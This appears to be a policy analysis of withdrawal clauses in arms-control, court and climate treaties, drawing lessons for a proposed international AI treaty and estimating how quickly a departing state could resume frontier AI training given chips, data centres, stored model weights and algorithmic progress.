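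For the next ten years North Korea claimed a special status in which the treaty only partly bound it. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, called this claim legally untenable, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). North Korea's 1994 deal with the United States to freeze its reactor broke down in late 2002. That December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, obstructed its cameras and ordered its inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993.

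Bunn and Timerbaev reject the claim. They argue that if North Korea was relying on its old notice, it was also relying on the reasons in that notice. Those were a military exercise ten years earlier and a complaint about inspectors, which were hardly extraordinary events related to nuclear proliferation. North Korea also had newer grievances, such as President Bush calling it part of an "axis of evil". But if those were its real reasons, it owed the other parties a new notice and another three months.

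Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, agreed that North Korea had not met the notice requirement but was less sure of the legal consequences. The NPT requires a departing state to give three months' notice, but does not expressly make this a condition of leaving. On one reading, the exit was valid at once, and North Korea owed compensation to any state that could show harm from the short notice. On another, the exit took effect after three months, whatever North Korea intended. Kirgis also thought that a duty of good faith might limit a state's freedom to judge its own supreme interests. Bunn and Timerbaev put more weight on the duty to send the Security Council reasons for withdrawing, which they take as a sign that the Council may judge those reasons.

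States never settled whether North Korea had left the NPT. On 10 April 2003, three months after North Korea announced its withdrawal, Japan said it saw no international consensus that the country had left. An IAEA official said that only the NPT's members could decide, and they met once every five years. According to NTI, most observers take 10 April as the exit date, although the parties have never issued a statement confirming it. AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reported that North Korea's envoy to the United Nations was still insisting in May 2026 that the treaty did not bind his country. The Rome Statute leaves much less room for such a dispute, because its exit clause fixes the date a withdrawal takes effect.

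North Korea violated the NPT during the three-month notice period. By 26 February 2003 it had restarted its reactor, according to American officials. In early March a group of former US officials warned that it seemed to be moving spent fuel containing enough plutonium for five or six weapons. The NPT allows a member without nuclear weapons to run a reactor, and even to separate plutonium, as long as inspectors can check where the material goes. North Korea could therefore have done much of this work lawfully, but it broke the treaty by running the reactor after expelling the inspectors.

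North Korea tested its first nuclear device three and a half years after its exit. It may have had a usable weapon much earlier, since Secretary of State Colin Powell said in February 2003 that it probably had one or two. But the material in dispute dated from before the first notice in 1993. Waiting the full three months in 2003 would have made little difference to a programme that was well over a decade old.

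### What the other parties did with the warning

The NPT's negotiators required notice to the UN Security Council so the Council would have time to act before a dangerous withdrawal took effect. After North Korea gave notice in 1993, the Council took two months to pass a resolution calling on North Korea to admit inspectors. The country refused, and China would not support anything stronger.

The Council did even less in 2003. On 12 February the IAEA's board voted 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to refer the case to the Council, which passed it to a group of experts a week later. The Council did not meet on the case again until 9 April, the day before the three-month notice period ended. By then China and Russia had blocked an American attempt to agree on a critical statement, and the Council's president could report only that all its members had expressed concern.

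Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, object that North Korea's announcement left the Security Council a single day to respond. The complaint is fair, but by everyone else's count the Council had three months, and it did not use them. The Council imposed sanctions within five days of North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, and imposed sanctions again after the second test in 2009 (International Peace Institute, *North Korea and the NPT*, 2010). The obstacle in 2003 was therefore disagreement more than lack of time. China and Russia wanted the United States to talk to North Korea directly, while the United States wanted other countries to take part. Six more months might have helped the diplomats, but China and Russia could still have vetoed Council action.

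Some governments acted on their own during those three months. The United States had long-range bombers in Guam by 6 March. China reportedly cut off North Korea's oil for three days after a missile test on 10 March, though it officially called the interruption unintentional. Neither step brought North Korea back into the treaty, but they show that single governments can act within weeks when a large international body cannot. This matters for an AI treaty because a few countries make most of the advanced chips and could stop selling them to a departing state.

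Russia had six months to prepare its response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty, and its formal response was mild. On 14 June 2002, one day after the exit, it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14*, 2002). START II had never entered into force, so Russia gave up little. Russia may have responded mildly because a handful of American interceptors could not have stopped a Russian attack with thousands of warheads. A state that left an AI treaty and trained a much more capable model might gain a larger advantage, and a mild response would then be a bigger mistake.

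Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares the American and North Korean exits and finds that neither country suffered for leaving and that the duty to state reasons restrained neither of them. The one large difference he points to is that the United States left because its plans would have broken its treaty, whereas North Korea had already broken the one it belonged to. The later sanctions on North Korea qualify his conclusion only slightly, since the UN Security Council imposed them for testing weapons, not for leaving.

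The remaining members of the mine convention had plenty of time to adjust to Finland's exit, but at least one important problem remains unsolved. Sweden, Finland's neighbour and NATO ally, is still a party and reads the convention strictly. According to Nordic Defence Sector, this reading prevents Swedish forces from planning or operating alongside Finnish anti-personnel mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a report by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), concludes that the allies will have to find solutions quickly. They still had not found them in November 2026, ten months after the exit and nineteen months after Finland announced it.

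A treaty can at least oblige the parties to meet. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory, the depositaries must call a conference between thirty and sixty days after they receive a notice of withdrawal. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) dates the American notice to 22 May and the conference to 6 July. Twelve European governments had already stated their regret, and the members held long discussions by video, but the United States left in November.

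In the same exit, the government also timed its notice to fit its own calendar. Congress had required the administration to inform it 120 days before giving notice. The administration ignored this requirement, which ensured that the six months would end before the next presidential term began in January 2021. With a twelve-month notice period, the next president would have taken office while the United States was still a party, and could have revoked the notice.

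Iran could be the next country to leave the NPT, but it had not given notice by late November 2026. Israel and the United States attacked it on 28 February. In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to their parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on how the United States behaved, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). On 23 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran was still a party and had made no decision, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

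Other governments can follow Iran's debate about leaving the NPT, which has already given them about two months of warning that the treaty does not require. Iran can also use those months to prepare. The NPT does not limit how long a member may threaten to leave before giving notice.

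## When waiting led states to reconsider or bargain

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and its record is a useful test of whether a longer wait keeps states in a treaty. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Since 2016, twelve governments have given notice that they would leave, and seven of those notices are still running. Of the other five governments, three revoked their notices and never left.

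| State | Notice given | Exit due | What changed during the notice period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19 October 2016 | 19 October 2017 | A court ruled the notice unconstitutional | Revoked 7 March 2017, after 4½ months |
| Burundi | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | Nothing | Left |
| The Gambia | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 | A new president took office | Revoked 10 February 2017, after 3 months |
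| Philippines | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | Nothing | Left |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 | A new government took office | Revoked 29 May 2026, four days before exit |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 | Nothing so far | Still running |

### Three revocations and two exits

None of the three governments that revoked a notice had simply changed its mind. In the Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh gave notice three weeks before an election, which he lost. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes the Gambia’s Decision to Rescind Its Withdrawal from Rome Statute* dates the revocation to 10 February 2017, within weeks of his successor, Adama Barrow, taking office. Barrow was keeping a campaign promise, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Statement on The Gambia's decision to retract its withdrawal notification* (2017).

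The South African government revoked its notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court against its will. The main opposition party sued, and in February 2017 the High Court ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval before it gave notice. In the United Nations' *Withdrawal of notification of withdrawal* (2017), the government gives compliance with that judgment as its only reason for revoking. It called the ruling "merely procedural" and said it would keep working to leave, according to JURIST's *South Africa cancels withdrawal from ICC* (2017). But the delay outlasted the government's wish to leave. Parliament never passed a withdrawal bill, President Jacob Zuma left office in 2018, and a later government said it did not intend to introduce one, according to the parliamentary monitoring site People's Assembly.

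Hungary came within four days of leaving the International Criminal Court. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government announced its withdrawal on 3 April 2025, as Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, arrived in Budapest despite the court's warrant for his arrest. The government gave formal notice two months later. Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, who announced the next day that Hungary would return to the court. The withdrawal was due to take effect in 50 days. The new parliament voted 133 to 37 on 27 May to stay, and the government notified the UN on 29 May, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court*. If Orbán had been able to give notice on the day he announced the withdrawal, Hungary would have left nine days before the election.

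Burundi and the Philippines kept the same presidents throughout their notice periods, and both left on schedule. The court's prosecutor was already examining killings by the security forces in both countries, so their governments had a strong reason to leave. Opponents of the Philippine withdrawal challenged it in court, much as the South African opposition had. But the Philippine Supreme Court didn't dismiss their case until March 2021, two years after the exit, when there was no longer a notice to revoke. The Philippines has had a new president since 2022, but the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, still lists the country as having left.

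The court made some use of the waiting period when its judges authorised an investigation into Burundi on 25 October 2017, two days before that country's exit took effect. Under the Rome Statute, the court also keeps its power over crimes committed while a state was a member. In March 2025, six years after Rodrigo Duterte had taken the Philippines out, the country's government arrested the former president and surrendered him to the court, according to Inquirer's *ICC ‘under assault’ by US, Russia*. The parties to an AI treaty would worry more about the training runs a state started after leaving than about its past violations.

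### The notices still running

Tajikistan gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court on 20 November 2026, the day Russian President Vladimir Putin visited, according to Meduza's *On day of Putin's visit, Tajikistan notifies UN of withdrawal* (2026). The court has had a warrant out for Putin since 2023. Tajikistan was obliged to arrest him but did not, either then or when he visited in 2025. The withdrawal takes effect on 20 November 2027, according to the United Nations' *Tajikistan* (2026), so the duty to arrest him continues until then. Four days after giving notice, the government had made no official statement about it, Xinhua reported.

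The other six states gave notice in mid-2026 or later. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali, all under military rule, did so in June, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel countries withdrawal from ICC betrays victims* (2026). Chad, Venezuela and the Pacific state of Naoero (formerly Nauru) followed after the United States began a diplomatic campaign in July to "dismantle the court", according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Some of these governments gave the other members more warning than the statute requires. Venezuela announced its decision in 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026), but did not file notice until 24 July 2026.

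The court's members have tried to use the year to persuade states to stay. In August their assembly urged Chad and Venezuela to remain and to bring their complaints to the assembly, according to ICTJ's *ICC Body Urges Chad and Venezuela to Reverse Course on Withdrawal* (2026). Neither had revoked its notice by late November. The three military governments look even less likely to reverse course, since they face little risk of losing an election or a court case.

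### How much the year achieved

With a shorter notice period, fewer states would probably have remained members. With six months' notice, Hungary would have left in December 2025, four months before its election. With three months, South Africa would have left about a month before the High Court ruled, and the Gambia's exit would have taken effect on the day it revoked its notice. Barrow and the South African judges might have moved faster to meet an earlier deadline, so three months might still have been enough in those two cases, but it could not have been enough in Hungary.

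Five completed notices are too few to give a reliable rate of reversal. The three reversals also had causes outside the treaty. The year's notice gave voters or judges time to overrule Jammeh, Zuma and Orbán, who had not changed their minds. A long notice period is therefore most useful in countries where someone can overrule the government, and may do very little elsewhere. The strength of the government's motive probably matters too. A government that left an AI treaty because it expected a decisive technical lead would be about as determined as one whose own officials faced prosecution.

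In the Gambia and Hungary, the notice period may have prevented only a short gap in membership. Both countries' new leaders wanted to stay in the International Criminal Court. If the exits had gone ahead, both countries could have rejoined the Rome Statute, with membership starting two to three months after they filed. The court takes years over most cases, so a short gap would have done it limited harm.

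A state can also stay in a treaty without complying with it. Hungary let Netanyahu come and go while it was a full member, and South Africa had done the same with Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2015. NPWJ, a group that campaigns for international justice, welcomed Hungary's decision to leave, arguing that a state that will not arrest fugitives should not enjoy the privileges of membership. The members of an AI treaty would have more reason to want a doubtful member to stay, provided it still admitted inspectors.

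### Article 50 as a bargaining deadline

Britain's exit from the European Union tested a notice period meant for bargaining. British voters chose to leave in June 2016, but the other governments refused to negotiate until Britain gave formal notice. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval before giving notice. Parliament approved, so Britain avoided the defect that undid South Africa's notice. Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice on 29 March 2017. Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, Britain was then due to leave on 29 March 2019, with or without an agreement on the terms.

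Once the two years had started, delay mostly weakened Britain's position. Its government wanted an agreement before the deadline, and the other 27 governments could largely decide the order in which issues were discussed. Talks began on 19 June 2017, after May had used some of the time for an election. The EU would not discuss future relations until Britain had made enough progress on its outstanding payments, citizens' rights and the Irish border, and that progress took until December. The two sides endorsed an agreement on 25 November 2018, with four months left. The House of Commons then rejected it three times, the last time on the day Britain had been due to leave.

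The governments extended the deadline three times:

| Agreed in | New exit date | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 12 April 2019, or 22 May if the Commons approved the agreement | The Commons had rejected the agreement twice |
| April 2019 | 31 October 2019 | The Commons had rejected it a third time |
| October 2019 | 31 January 2020 | Parliament had passed a law requiring the prime minister to ask for more time |

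Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, 34 months after it gave notice. Any one of the 27 other members could have refused to extend the deadline. The deadlines brought the two sides back to negotiations, and they settled a revised agreement two weeks before the October 2019 deadline. But the deadlines also led to repeated last-minute crises, since British politicians who disliked the agreement could hope for better terms if they held out.

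The extra time also changed the government, though not in the way it did in Hungary. May resigned, and Boris Johnson, who was more determined to leave, replaced her in July 2019. In December he won an election on a promise to finish the withdrawal. A longer wait gives both opponents and supporters of withdrawal another chance.

During the notice period, a group of Scottish politicians asked whether Britain could call off its withdrawal. On 10 December 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Wightman* that a state may revoke its notice without the other governments' consent until a withdrawal agreement enters into force or, if there is none, until the two years and any extension run out. The state must first decide to revoke through a democratic process that follows its own constitution, then notify the European Council, the body of EU heads of government, in writing. The revocation must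 be "unequivocal and unconditional". The state then keeps its membership on the same terms as before.

The European Commission and the Council of the EU had argued that revocation should require the European Council's unanimous consent. They feared that a state unhappy with the negotiations could revoke its notice just before the deadline and give it again, gaining another two years to bargain. The judges accepted that a state decides for itself whether to leave, and reasoned that giving the others a veto could force it out against its will. To guard against abuse, they required revocation to be unconditional. This makes a tactical revocation harder to justify, but it would not be easy to prove that a government secretly planned to give notice again.

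The ruling also held that revocation ends the withdrawal procedure. A state that later changed its mind would have to give new notice and wait the full period. An AI treaty would benefit from the same rule, because North Korea claimed in 2003 that it could revive a suspended notice that had one day left.

Britain feared reaching the deadline without an agreement because it wanted something from the other members. A state leaving an AI treaty's compute cap to train a larger model would only need to wait. The deadline would put the most pressure on the remaining parties, who would have to offer something before it passed. North Korea obtained talks with the United States this way in 1993. An extension by mutual consent would help only if the departing state thought a better offer was coming.

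### The two American exits from the Paris Agreement

The first American exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after President Trump lost the election. Joe Biden had promised to rejoin on the first day of his presidency. He kept that promise, and the United States became a party again in February 2021, 107 days after leaving. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause largely muted the effect of the withdrawal.

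Their conclusion applies better to US membership in the Paris Agreement than to US climate policy. When Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, he also said the United States would immediately stop carrying out its national climate target and stop paying into the UN's Green Climate Fund. The agreement requires each party to set a target but does not legally oblige it to meet that target, so the government could do much of this while still a member. A compute cap in an AI treaty would be a firmer obligation than a national climate target.

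The effective four-year wait covered nearly all of Trump's first term, which ran from 20 January 2017 to 20 January 2021, so the United States was outside the agreement for only the last 77 days. This was partly luck, because the agreement entered into force four days before the 2016 election and its four years ran out almost exactly at the next one. If it had entered into force a year earlier, the same clause would have let Trump complete the exit in November 2019.

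By Trump's second term, the lock-in had expired and only the one-year notice period remained. Trump ordered the withdrawal on the first day of the new term, the UN received the notice on 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. Unless he reverses the decision, the United States will have spent almost three years outside the agreement by the time his term ends on 20 January 2029, compared with 77 days in his first term. Under the order, the United States would also treat its obligations as ended as soon as it gave notice, so the government did not accept that it had to wait the year.

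A longer notice period makes it more likely that a country will hold an election before its withdrawal takes effect. For a rough estimate, suppose a country votes every four years and its government is equally likely to give notice at any point between elections. The chance that an election falls within the notice period is then about 6 percent for three months, 12.5 percent for six months, 25 percent for a year and 50 percent for two years. The chance of a reversal is lower, because incumbents often win and a new government needs time to take office. A government set on leaving can also give notice early in its term, as Trump did in 2025.

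Only a wait of about four years would reliably outlast an American presidential term, and a lock-in gives that protection only once. A treaty could renew the protection by allowing notice only at fixed intervals, as some of the investment treaties studied by Huikuri and Shim do. But this rule would also delay a member that wanted to leave because a rival was cheating.

The first American exit from the Paris Agreement made little difference to the climate, because emissions accumulate over decades. Under an AI treaty, the same 107-day absence could matter a great deal, because a state could complete a 100-day training run in that time and still have the model after it rejoined. The Rome Statute, the EU treaty and the Paris Agreement do not limit anything that could shift the balance of power so quickly, so their members could safely wait for a change of government, while the parties to an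 AI treaty might not be able to.

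## Estimating how fast a departing state could resume frontier AI development

Resumption time is the time between the day a withdrawal takes effect and the day the state reaches the AI capabilities the treaty exists to prevent. It depends mainly on what the treaty let the state keep. A state could fit a 100-day training run into a 107-day absence only if the chips were in place and working when the absence began. A state that had handed over its chips could need years before it trained anything large.

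A state starting from nothing would have to obtain chips, house and power them, connect them into a working cluster, train a model, and then improve the model with further training. The states that matter most would already have completed some of these steps. A state that has been running large data centres under a compute cap already has its chips, and if it also has a strong model in storage, it could go straight to further training.

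### How long a training run takes

The size of the training run determines how many chips the state needs, so it is the natural place to start. The formula is:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long training would take on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick for AI computing capacity, under a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but twice as fast to process. At 50 percent utilization, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about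 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, since a hidden cluster of that size could hardly complete a banned run.

Large data centres are far faster. The largest in the world is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, projected in June 2026 that Colossus 2 would reach the capacity of 1.1 million H100s in July. The table applies the same speed and utilization to three sizes of cluster.

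| Size of run | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1.1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | 12 days | 26 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2,000 years | 117 days | 11 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 20,000 years | 3.2 years | 3½ months |

The largest training runs of early 2025, such as Grok 3's, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. A site the size of Colossus 2 could repeat even a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days.

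The times in the table are low estimates. Scher and colleagues describe their 50 percent utilization as realistic but optimistic, and a cautious developer might prefer 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, every run takes two and a half times as long, so 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers also run many smaller experiments before a large run, and a run can fail partway.

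Developers rarely have a reason to train for as long as ten months. Epoch AI estimates that a run stops being worthwhile at about nine months, with a range of roughly six to fourteen, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods could end up with a better model. This reasoning is weaker for a state leaving a treaty that has slowed progress in chips and methods everywhere, because the state would gain less by waiting. But the state would probably be in a hurry, and it could shorten the run by using more chips.

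### Getting chips, buildings and power

The leading AI countries already have enough chips for a large run. By late 2025, customers around the world had received chips with the capacity of about 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A cluster of 100,000 H100s is less than 1 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that most AI computing capacity probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so a determined government could take over chips that now serve other customers instead of relying on an AI developer's chips.

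A state without enough chips would have to rent or buy them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that renting up to about $30 million of capacity takes almost no time, and that buying between $30 million and $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a billion dollars would buy roughly 32,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 37 days. Money is therefore not much of an obstacle for a medium-sized country, if somebody is willing to sell it the chips.

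That condition may be hard to meet. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, according to the 2026 essay *AI breakout time*. If the remaining parties controlled these companies' exports, a departing state would have to rely on the chips and machines it already had or could make itself.

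China can make AI chips itself, though on a smaller scale. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips and has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Colossus 2 is as large as projected, Horinger has the computing power of roughly 77,000 H100s. A training run there would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and five months to reach 10²⁷. A country far behind in chipmaking can therefore still have enough compute for a training run that would worry other countries.

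Chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity. The largest sites draw a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and cost around $30 billion. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large American sites estimated that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The shortest time was a projection for Colossus 2, and the site's later growth supports it. Colossus 2 had no working capacity in February 2025, the equivalent of 280,000 H100 chips that October, and 560,000 by April 2026.

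Smaller sites can go up faster. xAI, now SpaceXAI, says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built the first Colossus in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. Epoch AI's records show a longer gap of about five and a half months between the first 100,000 chips and the second. Even so, in about four months a well-funded company built a cluster from nothing that could finish a 10²⁶ run in 12 days. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) bases a proposed notice period on construction times like these.

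Ordinary projects are much slower. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) reports that the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets and that the average wait for power is four years. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so their owners have evidently found ways around the queue for power. A government that considered AI vital to its security could move its own project to the front of that queue.

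A state could save most of this time by keeping finished buildings. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating about 150 days after its roof is completed, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks of chips and connecting the network. The wait is longer if cooling or power is not ready. If a treaty removed chips but left powered, empty halls, a departing state would therefore need about five months of installation work once it had new chips.

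### Restarting the cluster and improving the model

Estimates of how long it would take to restart idle chips are mostly guesswork. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If the chips stayed in their racks, with cooling and power connected, engineers might need a few weeks to test the cluster, replace failed parts and update the software. Since Epoch AI's 150 days cover installing everything in an empty hall, five months seems a reasonable upper limit for a site that inspectors had kept in good order.

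Chips that had stayed in use might also need some work. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one for customers. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest letting operators connect their chips only with links that are fast enough to serve customers but too slow for training. Under such a rule, a departing state would have to recable its data centres before a large training run, which would delay it by perhaps weeks if the cables were in storage nearby.

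Once the state has a trained model, it can improve the model with further training, for instance by having it attempt difficult problems and rewarding good answers. The Decoder reported that this stage typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 17 minutes to three hours. The draft treaty therefore sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that existed before it. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were free to download, so a limit on new models alone would still have allowed progress through further training of existing ones.

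The 2025 figures are probably too low now. At the time, developers were increasing the computation for this stage tenfold every three to five months, and The Decoder expected it to match the total training computation of leading models as early as 2026. If it has, further training takes about as long as the original run on the same chips. People also have to prepare the problems, check how the model is getting its answers and correct what goes wrong, so this stage can take weeks even when it uses little computation.

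### Four cases

How long these stages take in total depends on what the treaty did with chips and factories. The table's estimates are for a training run of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, and assume that the state did not prepare before its exit took effect.

| What the treaty left in place | What the state still has to do | Rough resumption time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running under a compute cap | Switch them to training, then train | Days to four months |
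| Chips in place but switched off | Restart the cluster, then train | One to nine months |
| Factories, but no large stock of chips | Obtain and install chips, perhaps build data centres, then train | Eight months to four years |
| Neither chips nor factories | Rebuild the industry, then everything else | A decade or more |

If the chips are already running under a cap, the training run accounts for almost all of the delay. The state has working data centres, engineers who operate them every day and probably a good model to start from. A site as large as Colossus 2 could finish even the bigger run in 11 days, while 100,000 H100s would take 117 days. A state under a compute cap alone is therefore much closer to the forbidden capability than members of most of the arms treaties were to a working weapon.

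Keeping chips switched off adds between a few weeks and five months to the time a departing state needs to resume frontier development, depending on how well the site has survived and how many people still know how to run it. This is a modest gain for a large sacrifice, because the parties could not use the chips for everyday services in the meantime. Switching chips off also helps inspectors, who can more easily notice a supposedly idle data centre drawing power than distinguish one kind of computation from another.

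If the chips were gone but the factories remained, the lower estimate includes about six months to buy chips, a few weeks to install the first of them in buildings that were ready, and one or two months to train. The upper estimate includes up to 3.6 years to build a new gigawatt site, followed by the longer training run. Much depends on where the factories are. A state with its own factories could order them to produce for it at once, unless the treaty had made them switch to other products. Switching back could then take about two years, which is Epoch AI's estimate for a major plant upgrade. A state that relied on foreign factories would depend on the cooperation of governments it had just alarmed.

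Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to resume frontier AI development if the parties had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. They do not derive the figure in detail, but it is plausible, since the country would have to reproduce the work of TSMC, ASML and their specialised suppliers. The estimate holds only if nobody had hidden a stockpile. Their own draft treaty would instead keep existing chips in use under inspection, as a compromise between the cost of the treaty and the speed of a breakout. They are optimistic that good verification and a will to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter breakout time.

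Preparation during the notice period can remove the differences between these cases. A state that had no chips when it gave notice, but was free to buy and build, might need only days or months for the training run once its withdrawal took effect.

### What shortens the time

A state that has stored a model can avoid repeating most of the original training run. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a file that a developer can keep for years and copy in hours. Developers also have unreleased models that they use internally. If the treaty limits new training but lets developers keep such models, a departing state starts from the strongest one it holds, which outsiders may never have seen.

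*AI breakout time* defines breakout time as the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, and argues that a treaty should set its limits to keep this time long. Better models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than the fifth before it. The essay would have the parties destroy the weights of their most advanced models if that were necessary to lengthen breakout time. Even then, a departing state could restart from the best model already available for download, which was six to eight months behind the leading models in September 2026.

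The essay also treats models and chips as partial substitutes. A treaty that let its members keep a stronger model might achieve the same breakout time by allowing them fewer chips, for example half as many. Nobody knows how many fewer chips would offset a given improvement in the model, but the tradeoff is useful to negotiators because some governments may find it easier to give up chips than to delete a model that cost them billions, while others may prefer to delete the model.

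Better algorithms shorten training even when a state gains no chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the central rate, a capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP when the treaty began would take about 4 × 10²⁴ five years later. On 100,000 H100s, the training run would shrink from 117 days to 12 hours, or to nearly four days at the slow end of the range and about 20 minutes at the fast end. A notice period based on today's training times is therefore likely to go out of date quickly.

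Scher and colleagues would ban research on more efficient training for this reason. Without a ban, the largest cluster that the treaty could safely leave unmonitored would also shrink by two-thirds each year. At that pace, after about five years, 16 H100s could achieve in one year what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Even a ban that only slowed progress would help a lot. If training efficiency improved by 30 percent a year instead of tripling, the 117-day run would still take about a month after five years.

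However, progress is uneven from year to year. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A state that secretly made a similar discovery during the treaty could resume frontier development much sooner after leaving than anyone else had calculated.

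Growth in the number of chips has a similar effect, and AI that does AI research would strengthen it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. Research has diminishing returns in the model, so quadrupling computing capacity only doubles the speed of research. Better AI systems also speed up research, which runs ten times as fast at the end of the period studied as at the start, given the same computing capacity.

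In one version, the country that is behind secretly breaks the pause and tries to reach the capability level at which the leader paused. This takes 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The time falls because the country has more chips, while the capability gap stays the same. If it had as much computing capacity as the leader when the pause began, it would need only 4.4 months even then.

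Another of Gan's results is more relevant to a leading country that withdraws openly. At full speed, the leader in the model needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it first pauses while its computing capacity grows, it needs about 11 months after a one-year pause, six and a half after a two-year pause, and 3.6 after a three-year pause. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario and did not estimate them from data, so the exact figures mean little. But in any model in which more chips make research faster, members of a treaty that paused training without limiting chips would need less time to resume every year.

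Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the same objection to an actual proposal. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Under the plan, the United States and China would stop improving AI software around 2030 but keep building data centres. Forethought estimates that computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The extra capacity could help with safety research, but if the deal failed, AI that improves itself would have far more chips. By Gan's rule, a hundred times the computing would make research ten times as fast.

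### What lengthens the time

A long treaty would disperse the few people with the skills to resume frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research that their draft agreement forbids. After some years, many would have moved to other fields or countries, and new graduates would never have trained a large model. A departing state could call its experts back, but they would need time to relearn their skills. AI models that write code and run experiments would make up for some of the loss, and a state that kept its best models might be delayed only slightly.

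Chips wear out and fall behind newer designs within a few years. Suppose a state could not replace its chips and a fifth of them failed each year. After five years it would have about a third of them left, and a training run that once took 117 days would take about a year. A treaty would have to restrict replacements to slow a departing state in this way, and few governments would agree to let their data centres decay, since hospitals, banks and other users rely on the same chips.

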